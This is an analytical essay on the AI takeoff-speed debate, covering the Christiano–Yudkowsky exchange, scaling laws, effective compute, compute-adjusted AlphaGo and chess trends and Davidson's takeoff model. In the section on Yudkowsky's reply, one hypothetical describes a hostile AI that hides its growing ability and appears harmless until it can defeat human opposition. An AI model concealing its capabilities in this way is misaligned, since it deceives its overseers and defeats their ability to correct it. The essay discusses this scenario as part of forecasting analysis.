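# Whether compute-normalized progress curves are the right lens for AI takeoff

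## The takeoff dispute and where compute enters it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers have disagreed about how long takeoff would last and how steady it would be since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superhuman in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2021, and Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky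 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarized their exchange for outsiders.

The answer affects how people should prepare. In a gradual takeoff, as Alexander describes it, the transformation would be obvious before it became catastrophic. Developers could test systems slightly below human level, governments would have time to react, and the outcome would depend on competition among many states and companies. A sudden takeoff would give little warning. Researchers would need their safety methods ready before they had a powerful system to test them on, and whoever built the first one might control what followed. People therefore have more reason to work on institutions if they expect a gradual takeoff, and on technical details now if they expect a sudden one.

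Computing power entered this argument as evidence. AI performance often jumps when plotted against the calendar, but is often smooth when plotted against the computing power used for each model. Gradualists can point to the smooth plot, though how much it supports their view depends on what "gradual" means.

### Continuity and speed

A takeoff is continuous if it contains no large jumps above the earlier trend. A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate, on some stated metric. Neither definition depends on how long takeoff lasts. If a system's score has doubled every month for years and keeps doing so, it will rise about 4,000-fold over the next twelve months without a jump, and most people would call that fast. A field could also gain fifteen years' worth of progress in one afternoon and then return to its old, slow rate for decades. That would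 be a discontinuity, but the field's progress over a lifetime would still be slow.

The common phrase "slow takeoff" blurs the distinction. It usually refers to Christiano's forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So even in the "slow" scenario, the world economy grows six or seven times faster than it does today, and then faster still. Christiano's forecast is about the order of these doublings, and Alexander reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

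World output is also a coarse measure of gradual change. A short online essay, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and over 400% in the fourth. Economists who watched only the total would see two fairly ordinary years and then an explosion, even though the AI sector followed a steady exponential throughout. By Christiano's criterion, this would count as a fast takeoff, or very nearly one.

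### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano argues that if someone can build a remarkable technology this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and that version would still have been worth having. He infers that before there is an AI system that can transform the world in months, there should be systems that can transform it over several years. Those weaker systems would already have sped up the economy and shifted the military balance. The most powerful system would therefore arrive in a world in great upheaval, and its advantage over its immediate predecessors would be modest.

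The argument needs a further premise, because a weaker version of an AI can be possible without anyone building it. Christiano's premise is that investment follows value. He reasons that if a company could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, it would very likely have been worth raising half that sum six months earlier for a weaker AI that could still transform the world and earn enormous profits. When many well-funded groups compete, they find the easy improvements early, so a trivial change that makes a product ten times better does not stay undiscovered for long. Christiano accepts that jumps happen in areas where few people have been working, and this is largely how he explains AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players. He expects such areas to become rare as more money goes into AI.

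He also appeals to history. Alexander cites British economic output, which over the long run follows a smooth exponential in which the Industrial Revolution is hard to pick out. Chess engines, computers and ships also improved along fairly regular curves. These examples are some evidence, but a critic can ask who chose them and why they plotted output or engine strength. Both sides spent much of the 2021 exchange listing rival precedents. Christiano's were mostly whole industries, and Yudkowsky's were mostly single inventions such as the aeroplane, the atomic bomb and Bitcoin.

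None of this is reassuring. If weaker systems matter earlier, the world will start to change sooner than believers in sudden takeoff expect, and many actors will have powerful, imperfectly understood AI at the same time. Christiano's gradual takeoff could also be over within a few years of its first unmistakable signs.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky grants that some underlying quantity may well rise continuously throughout takeoff, but he thinks this barely weakens his position. An observer can nearly always find such a quantity afterwards, and a physically continuous process can still look abrupt to the people it affects.

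Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of them that go on to split another atom. At a factor of 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. At a factor of 1.001, the same million grow to about 22 billion. An engineer who raises the factor gradually from one value to the other sees almost nothing happen, and then a chain reaction. An hour before the first reactor sustained itself, there was a reactor that almost did, and it produced no useful power. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold. Alexander found the analogy hard to apply because nothing in AI research corresponds to the loss of neutrons. In his view, an AI that can improve itself at all is already above the threshold, and the open question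 is how quickly each improvement leads to the next.

A different version of the reply does not depend on the technology crossing a threshold. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, while in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable. Historians who later discovered the right metric would find that the rate of progress was the same in both years.

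Regulation and concealment can both make AI progress look more abrupt than it is. Regulators may take years to approve a self-driving car that already works, so AI that is good enough to raise economic output may not do so yet. An AI with hostile aims might also hide what it can do. If its ability is at 200 on some scale, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 to defeat human opposition, its best strategy is to appear harmless for a year. In both cases, visible progress stays flat while the underlying ability grows, so the first event to get past the regulators or the concealment looks like a sudden jump.

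Yudkowsky relies most on the precedent of human evolution, in which similar proportional increases in neurons had very different consequences. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. Monkeys and chimpanzees live in broadly similar ways, but humans developed mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft.

Christiano answers that natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and bred as chimpanzees, so large gains in tool-making and science went unrealized until some lineage happened to need them. A process tends to improve smoothly on the measure it optimizes but can jump suddenly on others. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so they should collect such gains as they go. Yudkowsky replies that humans weren't selected for nuclear engineering either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes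 and outwitting rivals turned out to be capable of building reactors, which suggests to him that a modest change in design can improve a mind in a great many domains at once. This is a factual disagreement about whether general intelligence has a core that arrives more or less whole. On the point about institutions, both could be right, because ability might rise smoothly and the world might still experience it as a shock.

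### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Neither man could settle the dispute with analogies. By 2021, AI researchers had what seemed to be more direct evidence: measurements of how a model's performance relates to the resources that went into it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For a language model, it depends on the number of parameters N (the values that training adjusts) and the number of training tokens D (words or pieces of words). Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly C = 6ND. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens needs about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

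During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. If it improved to one in five, the loss would fall to about 1.6. Older papers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (10 and 5 here), so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity.

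A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from resources. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form, in which loss falls toward a floor as a power of the resource:

L(C) = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

L∞ is the lower limit on the loss, however much compute is used, k is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls toward that limit as compute increases. The loss above L∞ forms a nearly straight line when plotted against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes.

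*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in Transformers, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. The researchers trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, varied the shape of the networks, and measured the loss on held-out web text. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of a bend at the upper end. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 much narrower layers.

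Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.05 for optimally allocated compute. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 3.4%, a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. To stay on this line, developers have to enlarge the model and the dataset together, because returns diminish when either stays fixed. The line must eventually flatten, although the formula has no floor, because loss cannot fall to zero on text that is partly unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that slopes differ between experimental regimes and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Even though the line has been straight so far, extending it to AI far beyond any yet built is an extrapolation.

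Better methods also lower the loss. Algorithmic efficiency measures how many times less compute a method needs than a reference method to reach the same performance, so a method that needs half the compute has an efficiency of two. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their estimate covers only pretraining and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason step by step.

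### One relation for both sides

These pieces fit into a single relation:

P(t) = F(A(t) × C(t))

C(t) is the training compute that developers use at time t, and A(t) is the algorithmic efficiency of their methods. Their product is effective compute, the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the reference method. F is the curve that converts effective compute into performance, and P(t) is the performance observed at time t. If a laboratory uses four times as much compute as last year and its methods have become twice as efficient, its effective compute has grown eightfold. With the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, its loss would be about 10% lower.

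The relation separates the shape of the road from the speed of travel. Let g_A and g_C be the growth rates of efficiency and compute. Then

rate of change of P = (slope of F on a logarithmic scale) × (g_A + g_C)

F determines only the slope of the curve, which is how much the loss falls for a given increase in effective compute. If every tenfold increase lowers the loss by 11%, the loss falls by 11% a year when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and by 11% a month when it grows tenfold a month. The plot of loss against effective compute would be the same in both cases.

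This relation assumes that one number can summarize the inputs and another the outputs. Both assumptions are strong. On the input side, a method may double the value of compute in a small model and increase it tenfold in a large one, in which case A has no single value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports efficiency gains that depend on scale in this way. Ho and colleagues built steady exponential progress in algorithms into their main model, so A(t) is smooth in their estimate partly because of the formula they chose. On the output side, P might be pretraining loss (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better), a benchmark score or an index that combines many benchmarks. F can be smooth for one of these and jagged for another. The relation is still useful because anyone who uses it to describe progress as smooth has to say which term is smooth.

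### The inference and the objection

Put briefly, the inference from compute curves to takeoff is this: F is smooth, therefore takeoff will be gradual.

At its best, the argument supplies the mechanism that Christiano's case for continuity lacked. His case requires a slightly worse version of every powerful system to exist beforehand, and a scaling law predicts how much worse a model will be if it is trained with less compute. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the compute raises the loss by only about 3.5%. If a model at one point on the curve could transform the world, a model a little further back should be able to do something very valuable, and some company will have had a strong reason to train it. The scaling law has also held across a more than millionfold increase in compute, so anyone who predicts a break just beyond the present frontier needs to explain why it would come there.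 The small exponent makes a sudden jump harder too, because large improvements take enormous multiples of compute, and an industry that already spends heavily on chips and power stations cannot easily multiply its spending overnight. New methods can raise A without new hardware, but in a crowded field most of these gains should be small, and many small gains add up to roughly steady progress.

The argument thus relies on F being smooth, on A and C growing at a moderate pace, and on P being a fair guide to what AI can do in the world. A gradualist can defend each of these assumptions separately, and Christiano does not rely on F alone.

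A simple objection to this is that governments, companies and the public experience progress over time, as P(t) describes it, and F has no time variable. F can stay smooth even if a developer suddenly spends a hundred times more on a training run, a discovery multiplies A in a single step, or AI systems speed up the research behind A. In each case the new model may land exactly on the old curve. A researcher who plotted it against effective compute could then report that nothing unusual had happened, even though everybody else had seen several years of progress arrive in a week. Using effective compute makes this more likely, because it counts a better algorithm as a larger value on the horizontal axis, so a sudden algorithmic improvement is by definition a move along the curve.

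The objection also applies to the vertical axis. In the 2021 debate, the forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that had astonished many people the year before, roughly continued the trend in perplexity on a standard set of texts. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody had been able to predict GPT-3's new abilities from that trend. Alexander restates the point with a hypothetical in which perplexity falls by one every year, and AI is useless at 80 but strong enough to take over the world at 79, so gradual progress in perplexity produces a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky compared the gradualist's reasoning to a shell game that substitutes a smoothly changing quantity that few people care about for an ability that everyone cares about.

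Christiano replied that if perplexity is the wrong measure, his critics should name a better one, such as the revenue AI earns or the jobs it does, and he would forecast gradual progress on that too. He and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn this into a test, since Yudkowsky also expects most trends to hold for now. As Alexander observes, the futures they expect look alike until the break Yudkowsky predicts.

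## Adjusting past jumps for compute: Go and chess

Chess and Go have the best records for testing whether sudden progress in AI looks smooth once adjusted for hardware. Programs have played chess since the 1950s and Go since about 1970, and enthusiasts have rated them for decades. In their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

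### How the adjustment works

The adjustment starts with the Elo rating scale, on which a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points. That is 64% for a 100-point lead, 76% for 200 points, and 91% for 400 points. The same gap means the same expected score anywhere on the scale, so it makes sense to measure progress in Elo points per year.

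Adjusting for compute requires knowing how many Elo points extra hardware adds. The cleanest test is to play a program against itself on different amounts of hardware. Grace (2013) collected such tests in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Go programs of that period gained roughly 100 Elo per doubling of computation in the middle of their range, and less with each further doubling. In chess, forum folklore put the gain at 60 Elo for doubling processor speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors.

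A looser method compares many programs from different years. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, plotted ratings against computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

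Those percentages can overstate the role of hardware. Computers got faster over the same decades in which programmers got better, so a regression on computing power alone attributes much of the programmers' contribution to hardware. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' experiments, not on the regression. Their fitted line also predicted the strength of individual Go programs only roughly, with a typical error of almost 400 Elo points.

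With a scale and a value for hardware, the rest is subtraction:

excess = ΔR − g × log₂(C₁/C₀) − s × Δt

ΔR is the rise in rating, g is the gain per doubling of compute, C₀ and C₁ are the old and new amounts of compute, Δt is the elapsed time, and s is the yearly rate of progress on constant hardware. The ordinary historical trend would be the wrong value for s because it already includes the effect of faster computers.

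A 2008 jump in chess ratings is the clearest example of the hardware step. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard machines. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the jump in SSDF's ratings was equal to four years of earlier progress. The association had just moved to computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time.

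Grace could separate the effect of the new machines from that of better software, using two estimates that agree. The average program on the list gained 120 points, although most of the software was unchanged. Two other rating lists, which had kept their old hardware, also jumped when the new Rybka appeared, but by about 120 points less. At the list's long-run rate of 50 points a year, 120 points is 2.4 years of progress, so the new machines account for a little over half of the jump and better software for the rest.

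### AlphaGo against the old trend

Nobody ran the older Go programs on DeepMind's hardware, so any adjustment for AlphaGo is rougher. One comes from a September 2021 discussion among Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Christiano measured the difference in playing strength in stones, because a weaker Go player may start with extra stones on the board. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank is worth about one stone.

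Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, a figure Christiano took from Grace's work. By 2012 the best of them played at about the fourth or fifth amateur rank. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, was four to five stones stronger. Christiano attributed one of those stones to greater runtime compute, meaning the hardware a program uses while it plays. That leaves three or four stones in about four years, which is close to the earlier rate and so doesn't look like a jump.

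DeepMind's hardware tests support the one-stone figure, but only when measured from 8 graphics processors (GPUs). An early AlphaGo was rated 2,890 with 8 GPUs and 3,140 with 176, a difference of 250 points, which is about one stone on DeepMind's scale, or 56 points per doubling. With a single GPU, the program was rated only 2,181. Going from 1 GPU to 176 therefore added about 960 points, or more than four stones, which is nearly all of AlphaGo's gain over the programs of 2012. How much of the gain hardware explains depends on what hardware one considers normal for a Go program of the time. Zen, a leading program, ran on four PCs in 2012.

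Deducting hardware from AlphaGo but not from the trend understates AlphaGo's lead, so the trend needs correcting too. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, hardware can account for roughly half of the long-run improvement in both games, though the chess estimates are very noisy. If so, better software contributed about half a stone a year in Go, or two stones in four years. AlphaGo Fan gained three or four stones after the deduction for hardware, which puts it one or two stones ahead of the corrected trend, or two to four years of software progress.

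Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress. He asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps, and suspected that somebody had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. He thought going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo difference, and that the graph showing progress of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the point about units. But when Christiano recalculated in Elo, his estimate of how far DeepMind had got ahead of schedule roughly doubled.

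In early 2016, before the match with Lee, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had argued for adjusting for data and effort as well as hardware. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs, whereas DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people and more hardware than any earlier Go project had reported. Rivals were also improving quickly. Facebook's program had climbed two or three ranks in a few months with the help of neural networks. The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only one year too early.

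Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but he did not think it obvious that AlphaGo had departed from a properly adjusted trend. As he pointed out, hardly anyone was modelling such trends carefully, so there was no agreed adjusted trend to compare AlphaGo with.

Brundage later applied the same standard to his own forecasts. When he reviewed his predictions for 2017, he marked three about Atari video games as correct. One was for a median score of 300%, which the Ape-X system plausibly reached using a lot of computing power. The best comparable system that used about as much computing power as those in the 2016 papers scored 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert he consulted, judged that all three forecasts would have failed if the systems had been compared at equal compute.

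### The versions after Fan Hui

Christiano raised the best objection to his first estimate. AlphaGo Fan was a prototype, and later versions improved so fast that measuring only up to October 2015 understates the jump. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) rates the whole series on one scale. The last version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. A chart from DeepMind (2017) adds Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs. The last column uses Christiano's figure of about 200 Elo a year for progress before AlphaGo.

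| Program | Date | Hardware during play | Elo | Gain on previous row, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | not given | about 1,900 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 2 |

Christiano put the final system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for the hardware used in play, and some more because self-play ratings exaggerate gaps at the top. That left seven to nine years, which he revised to ten in a later edit. He called the program AlphaZero, though the chart he used shows AlphaGo Zero.

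Adjusting for runtime compute makes the jump bigger in the last part of the series. AlphaGo Zero played on a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee, or 3.6 fewer doublings. At 56 to 100 points per doubling, this should have lowered its rating by 200 to 360 points. Instead, it was rated 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee and beat it by 100 games to 0. The adjusted gain is 1,650 to 1,800 points in nineteen months, which is eight or nine years of progress at the old rate.

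Silver and colleagues traced much of this to the design of the neural network. They trained four networks on the same data. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo. Using one network both to choose moves and to judge positions, instead of separate ones, added about 600 more. At 100 points per doubling, a team would need roughly 4,000 times the hardware to gain 1,200 points, and more once returns diminished.

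But counting the chips used in a match leaves out training compute. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself over 40 days of training. An earlier, smaller run took three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for every move. The network began with random moves, its rating climbed smoothly, and after 36 hours it passed AlphaGo Lee, which had taken months to train. The rating shows no jump when plotted against training compute, even though the program went from beginner to superhuman in about two days.

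### How rare such jumps are

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, still being updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have produced sudden progress, found historical data on a relevant metric, and used judgment to decide how to extrapolate the earlier trend. It then measured how many years early each advance came. If a metric stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year and now stands at 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts classes jumps of more than ten years as moderate discontinuities and those of more than a hundred as large, and doesn't count smaller ones. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

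They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 63 events that caused a discontinuity. Ten caused a robust jump of more than a century's progress on at least one metric, and the other 53 were smaller or less robust. They had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, but in none of the 6 trends that came closer to tracking a product's whole purpose. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are really trying to improve, although six trends is a small sample.

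Chess fits as well. Between 1984 and 2018, the top rating on the Swedish list never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was equivalent to four years. Its estimated size depends on the trend line used, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates it to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years. The list starts after the early decades of computer chess and ranks programs on standard machines, so it leaves out special-purpose computers such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

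AlphaGo is not among the 21 case studies, and AI Impacts has not investigated the claim that its successor AlphaZero was a discontinuity. Christiano's estimate would put the AlphaGo series as a whole right at the lower edge of the moderate category. But AI Impacts measures each data point separately, and when the series is split into versions, as in the table, none reaches ten years.

The choice of trend line can matter even more than it did in chess. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The choice of metric can remove a jump altogether. AI Impacts finds that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per unit of weight, but finds no clear advance in energy per dollar, which is a normalized measure like performance per unit of compute. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky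 predicted that some graph would surely make the atomic bomb look like business as usual, particularly one that divided destruction by the whole industry's spending.

### Chess strength in 1995 and in 2015

Chess is further complicated because the shares of progress due to hardware and software are not fixed. Fritz won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. A team using Stockfish 8, a program from about twenty years later, could have won that tournament with about 50 times less computing than Fritz used. A team running the old software on modern computers could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less money. By this comparison, hardware improved much more than software.

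The result reverses if the target is the playing strength of 2015. Fritz plays better on faster computers, but each doubling of speed adds less than the one before, and no practical amount of hardware would make it as strong as modern programs. Nearly all the improvement is then attributed to software, although the programs and the computers are the same as before.

The split between hardware and software gains can depend on which upgrade comes first. Suppose an old program is rated 2,400 on an old computer and 2,700 on a new one, while a new program is rated 2,900 on the old computer and 3,400 on the new one. The total gain is 1,000 points. If the owner upgrades the computer first, hardware accounts for 300 points and software for 700. If the owner installs the new program first, each accounts for 500. The split changes because the new program gains 200 more points from the new computer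 than the old program does, and those 200 points require both upgrades.

In terms of P = F(A × C), algorithmic efficiency A varies with playing strength. It is about 50 at the strength of 1995 and has no practical upper limit at the strength of 2015. Estimates that hardware explains half of the progress in chess, or 88% of it, therefore depend on the range of strength and the method. Subtracting a fixed number of rating points for each doubling of hardware works for small changes, as in 2008, but gets less reliable as the jump grows.

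Developing chess software also takes hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* notes that developers used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in chess programs, such as tables of solved endgames, opening books and learned rules of thumb. A program like this can run on a cheap machine but still depend on a lot of earlier computation. Stockfish 8 avoids part of this problem because it predates the neural networks that later versions use to evaluate positions.

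### A chess project with twenty years of secret progress

The factor of 50 suggests a thought experiment about takeoff. If one chess team in 1995 had received the next twenty years of everyone else's software, it could have matched the champion with a fiftieth of the computing power. With equal computing power, it would have been about 340 Elo points stronger, by the rule of thumb of 60 points per doubling of computing power, and would have scored about seven-eighths of the available points in a match.

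This gives gradualists some support. A twenty-year lead is far longer than any company could expect to keep, yet at this level of play a rival could cancel it by buying 50 times as much hardware. When money can substitute for ideas, competitors who are already spending heavily may be able to match a secret breakthrough by spending more.

But the extra computing needed to make up for older software rises steeply with the level of play. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 specialized processors to reach that level three years later. If the imaginary team had instead aimed for the strength of 2015, no rival in 1995 could have bought enough computing to match it with the old software. Making up for older software also assumes that 50 times more computing is available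 and that rivals have time to buy it before the match.

Adjusting for compute is useful because it identifies the cause of a jump, and different causes suggest different futures. If AlphaGo came mostly from a rich company taking up a neglected game, it fits Christiano's forecast that such jumps will become rarer. If it came mostly from new network designs, as the results for AlphaGo Zero suggest, then even a field with many competitors could produce another jump. The evidence suggests both contributed, but nobody has measured well how much each did.

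Adjusting for compute doesn't change how strong AlphaGo was when Lee Sedol played it. He faced its full rating, including whatever part came from DeepMind's hardware. After Fan Hui's defeat in October 2015, Lee said that he could beat AlphaGo, and he may well have been right about the version that beat Fan. The version he played five months later was almost 600 points stronger, enough to win about 97% of games against the earlier one.

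## From a compute curve to calendar time

A plot of AI performance against compute has no dates on it. To estimate how long takeoff will last, a forecaster also needs to know how fast developers will move along the curve, which depends on budgets, chip supply and research.

### Deriving the speed

Let x be the natural logarithm of effective compute, so x = ln A + ln C. By the chain rule,

dP/dt = (dP/dx) × (dx/dt) = (slope of F) × (g_A + g_C)

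Here g_A and g_C are continuous growth rates, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

The same relation gives a duration. Suppose an AI at the top of some range of capability needs R times as much effective compute as an AI at the bottom. If compute grows c-fold every year and algorithmic efficiency a-fold, crossing the range takes

T = ln R / (ln a + ln c) years

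F still matters because it determines R. If performance rises slowly with compute, a given improvement needs a large R and takes longer at any speed. But two people who agree about F, and therefore about R, can disagree about T by any amount.

If R = 100, effective compute increases a hundredfold, which lowers a language model's loss by about 21% with the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was falling about threefold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute was growing about 13.5-fold a year.

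| Situation | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Time to cross a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2025 trends continue | 4.5× a year | 3× a year | 1.8 years |
| Algorithms improve much faster | 4.5× a year | 30× a year | 0.9 years |
| Compute stops growing | no change | 3× a year | 4.2 years |
| A developer puts idle hardware into one giant run | 100× at once | no change | the length of the run |

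F, the start point and the end point are the same in all four rows. The last row also differs in what people would see along the way. At the 2025 pace, developers would have time to release several models of intermediate strength, and customers and governments would have time to react. If one run covers the whole range, the intermediate versions exist only as snapshots inside a data center, for a few days or weeks each. Christiano's argument for continuity depends on people building and using the weaker systems first, which a smooth F doesn't guarantee.

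These speeds are uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for yearly compute growth between 2022 and 2024. The interval is wide because most figures for the largest recent runs are informal guesses. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the crossing would take 3.1 years at the low end of compute growth and 1.3 at the high end. Developers also improve models after pretraining, for example by teaching them to use tools or to reason at length. Anthropic has informally estimated that this work adds another factor of three a year, which would shorten the time in the first row from 1.8 years to 1.2.

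Thirtyfold algorithmic progress a year would not be enough to double the overall pace. If compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithms have to improve about 40-fold a year for effective compute to grow at twice the 2025 rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that algorithms must more than double their growth rate if compute growth does not speed up too. She suggests 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, which implies that she attributes a larger share of past progress to algorithms than the 2025 estimates do.

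She was responding to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which had just been published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The assessment estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Outsiders can check little of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

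### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind in 2023. He defines takeoff as the time from AI that can automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that can automate all of them, weighting each task by its share of 2022 output. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reduce the model to the same division as the formula for T. The length of takeoff is the "difficulty gap" (how much more effective compute the second AI needs than the first) divided by the growth rate of effective compute. He measures the gap and the growth rate in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

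Davidson's median gap is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3,000. He gives two arguments for a much smaller gap. Brain size seems to have a large effect on intelligence, and automating just 20% of a job is hard in practice, so an AI that can do a fifth of the economy's work may be close to doing the rest. The argument for a large gap is that the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI suits some far better than others.

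To estimate the speed, he starts from the preceding decade, when effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed 0.5 of that, cheaper computing 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. During takeoff, he expects the contribution from spending to fall to 0.3 as budgets and chip supplies run short. Because AI would be helping with research, he expects cheaper computing to contribute 0.2 and better algorithms 0.8, bringing the total to 1.3 orders of magnitude a year.

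| Davidson's case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

In Davidson's model, capability rises continuously with effective compute in every case, yet the longest takeoff lasts 32 times as long as the shortest. In the median case, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of the world's work to being able to do all of it in about three years. Davidson also thinks superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would more likely than not follow within another twelve months.

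Economic growth would speed up abruptly. In his median results, the doubling time of world output is 21 years a decade before full automation, 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go and 0.7 years with one to go. Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and on numbers like these it is a close call whether that would happen.

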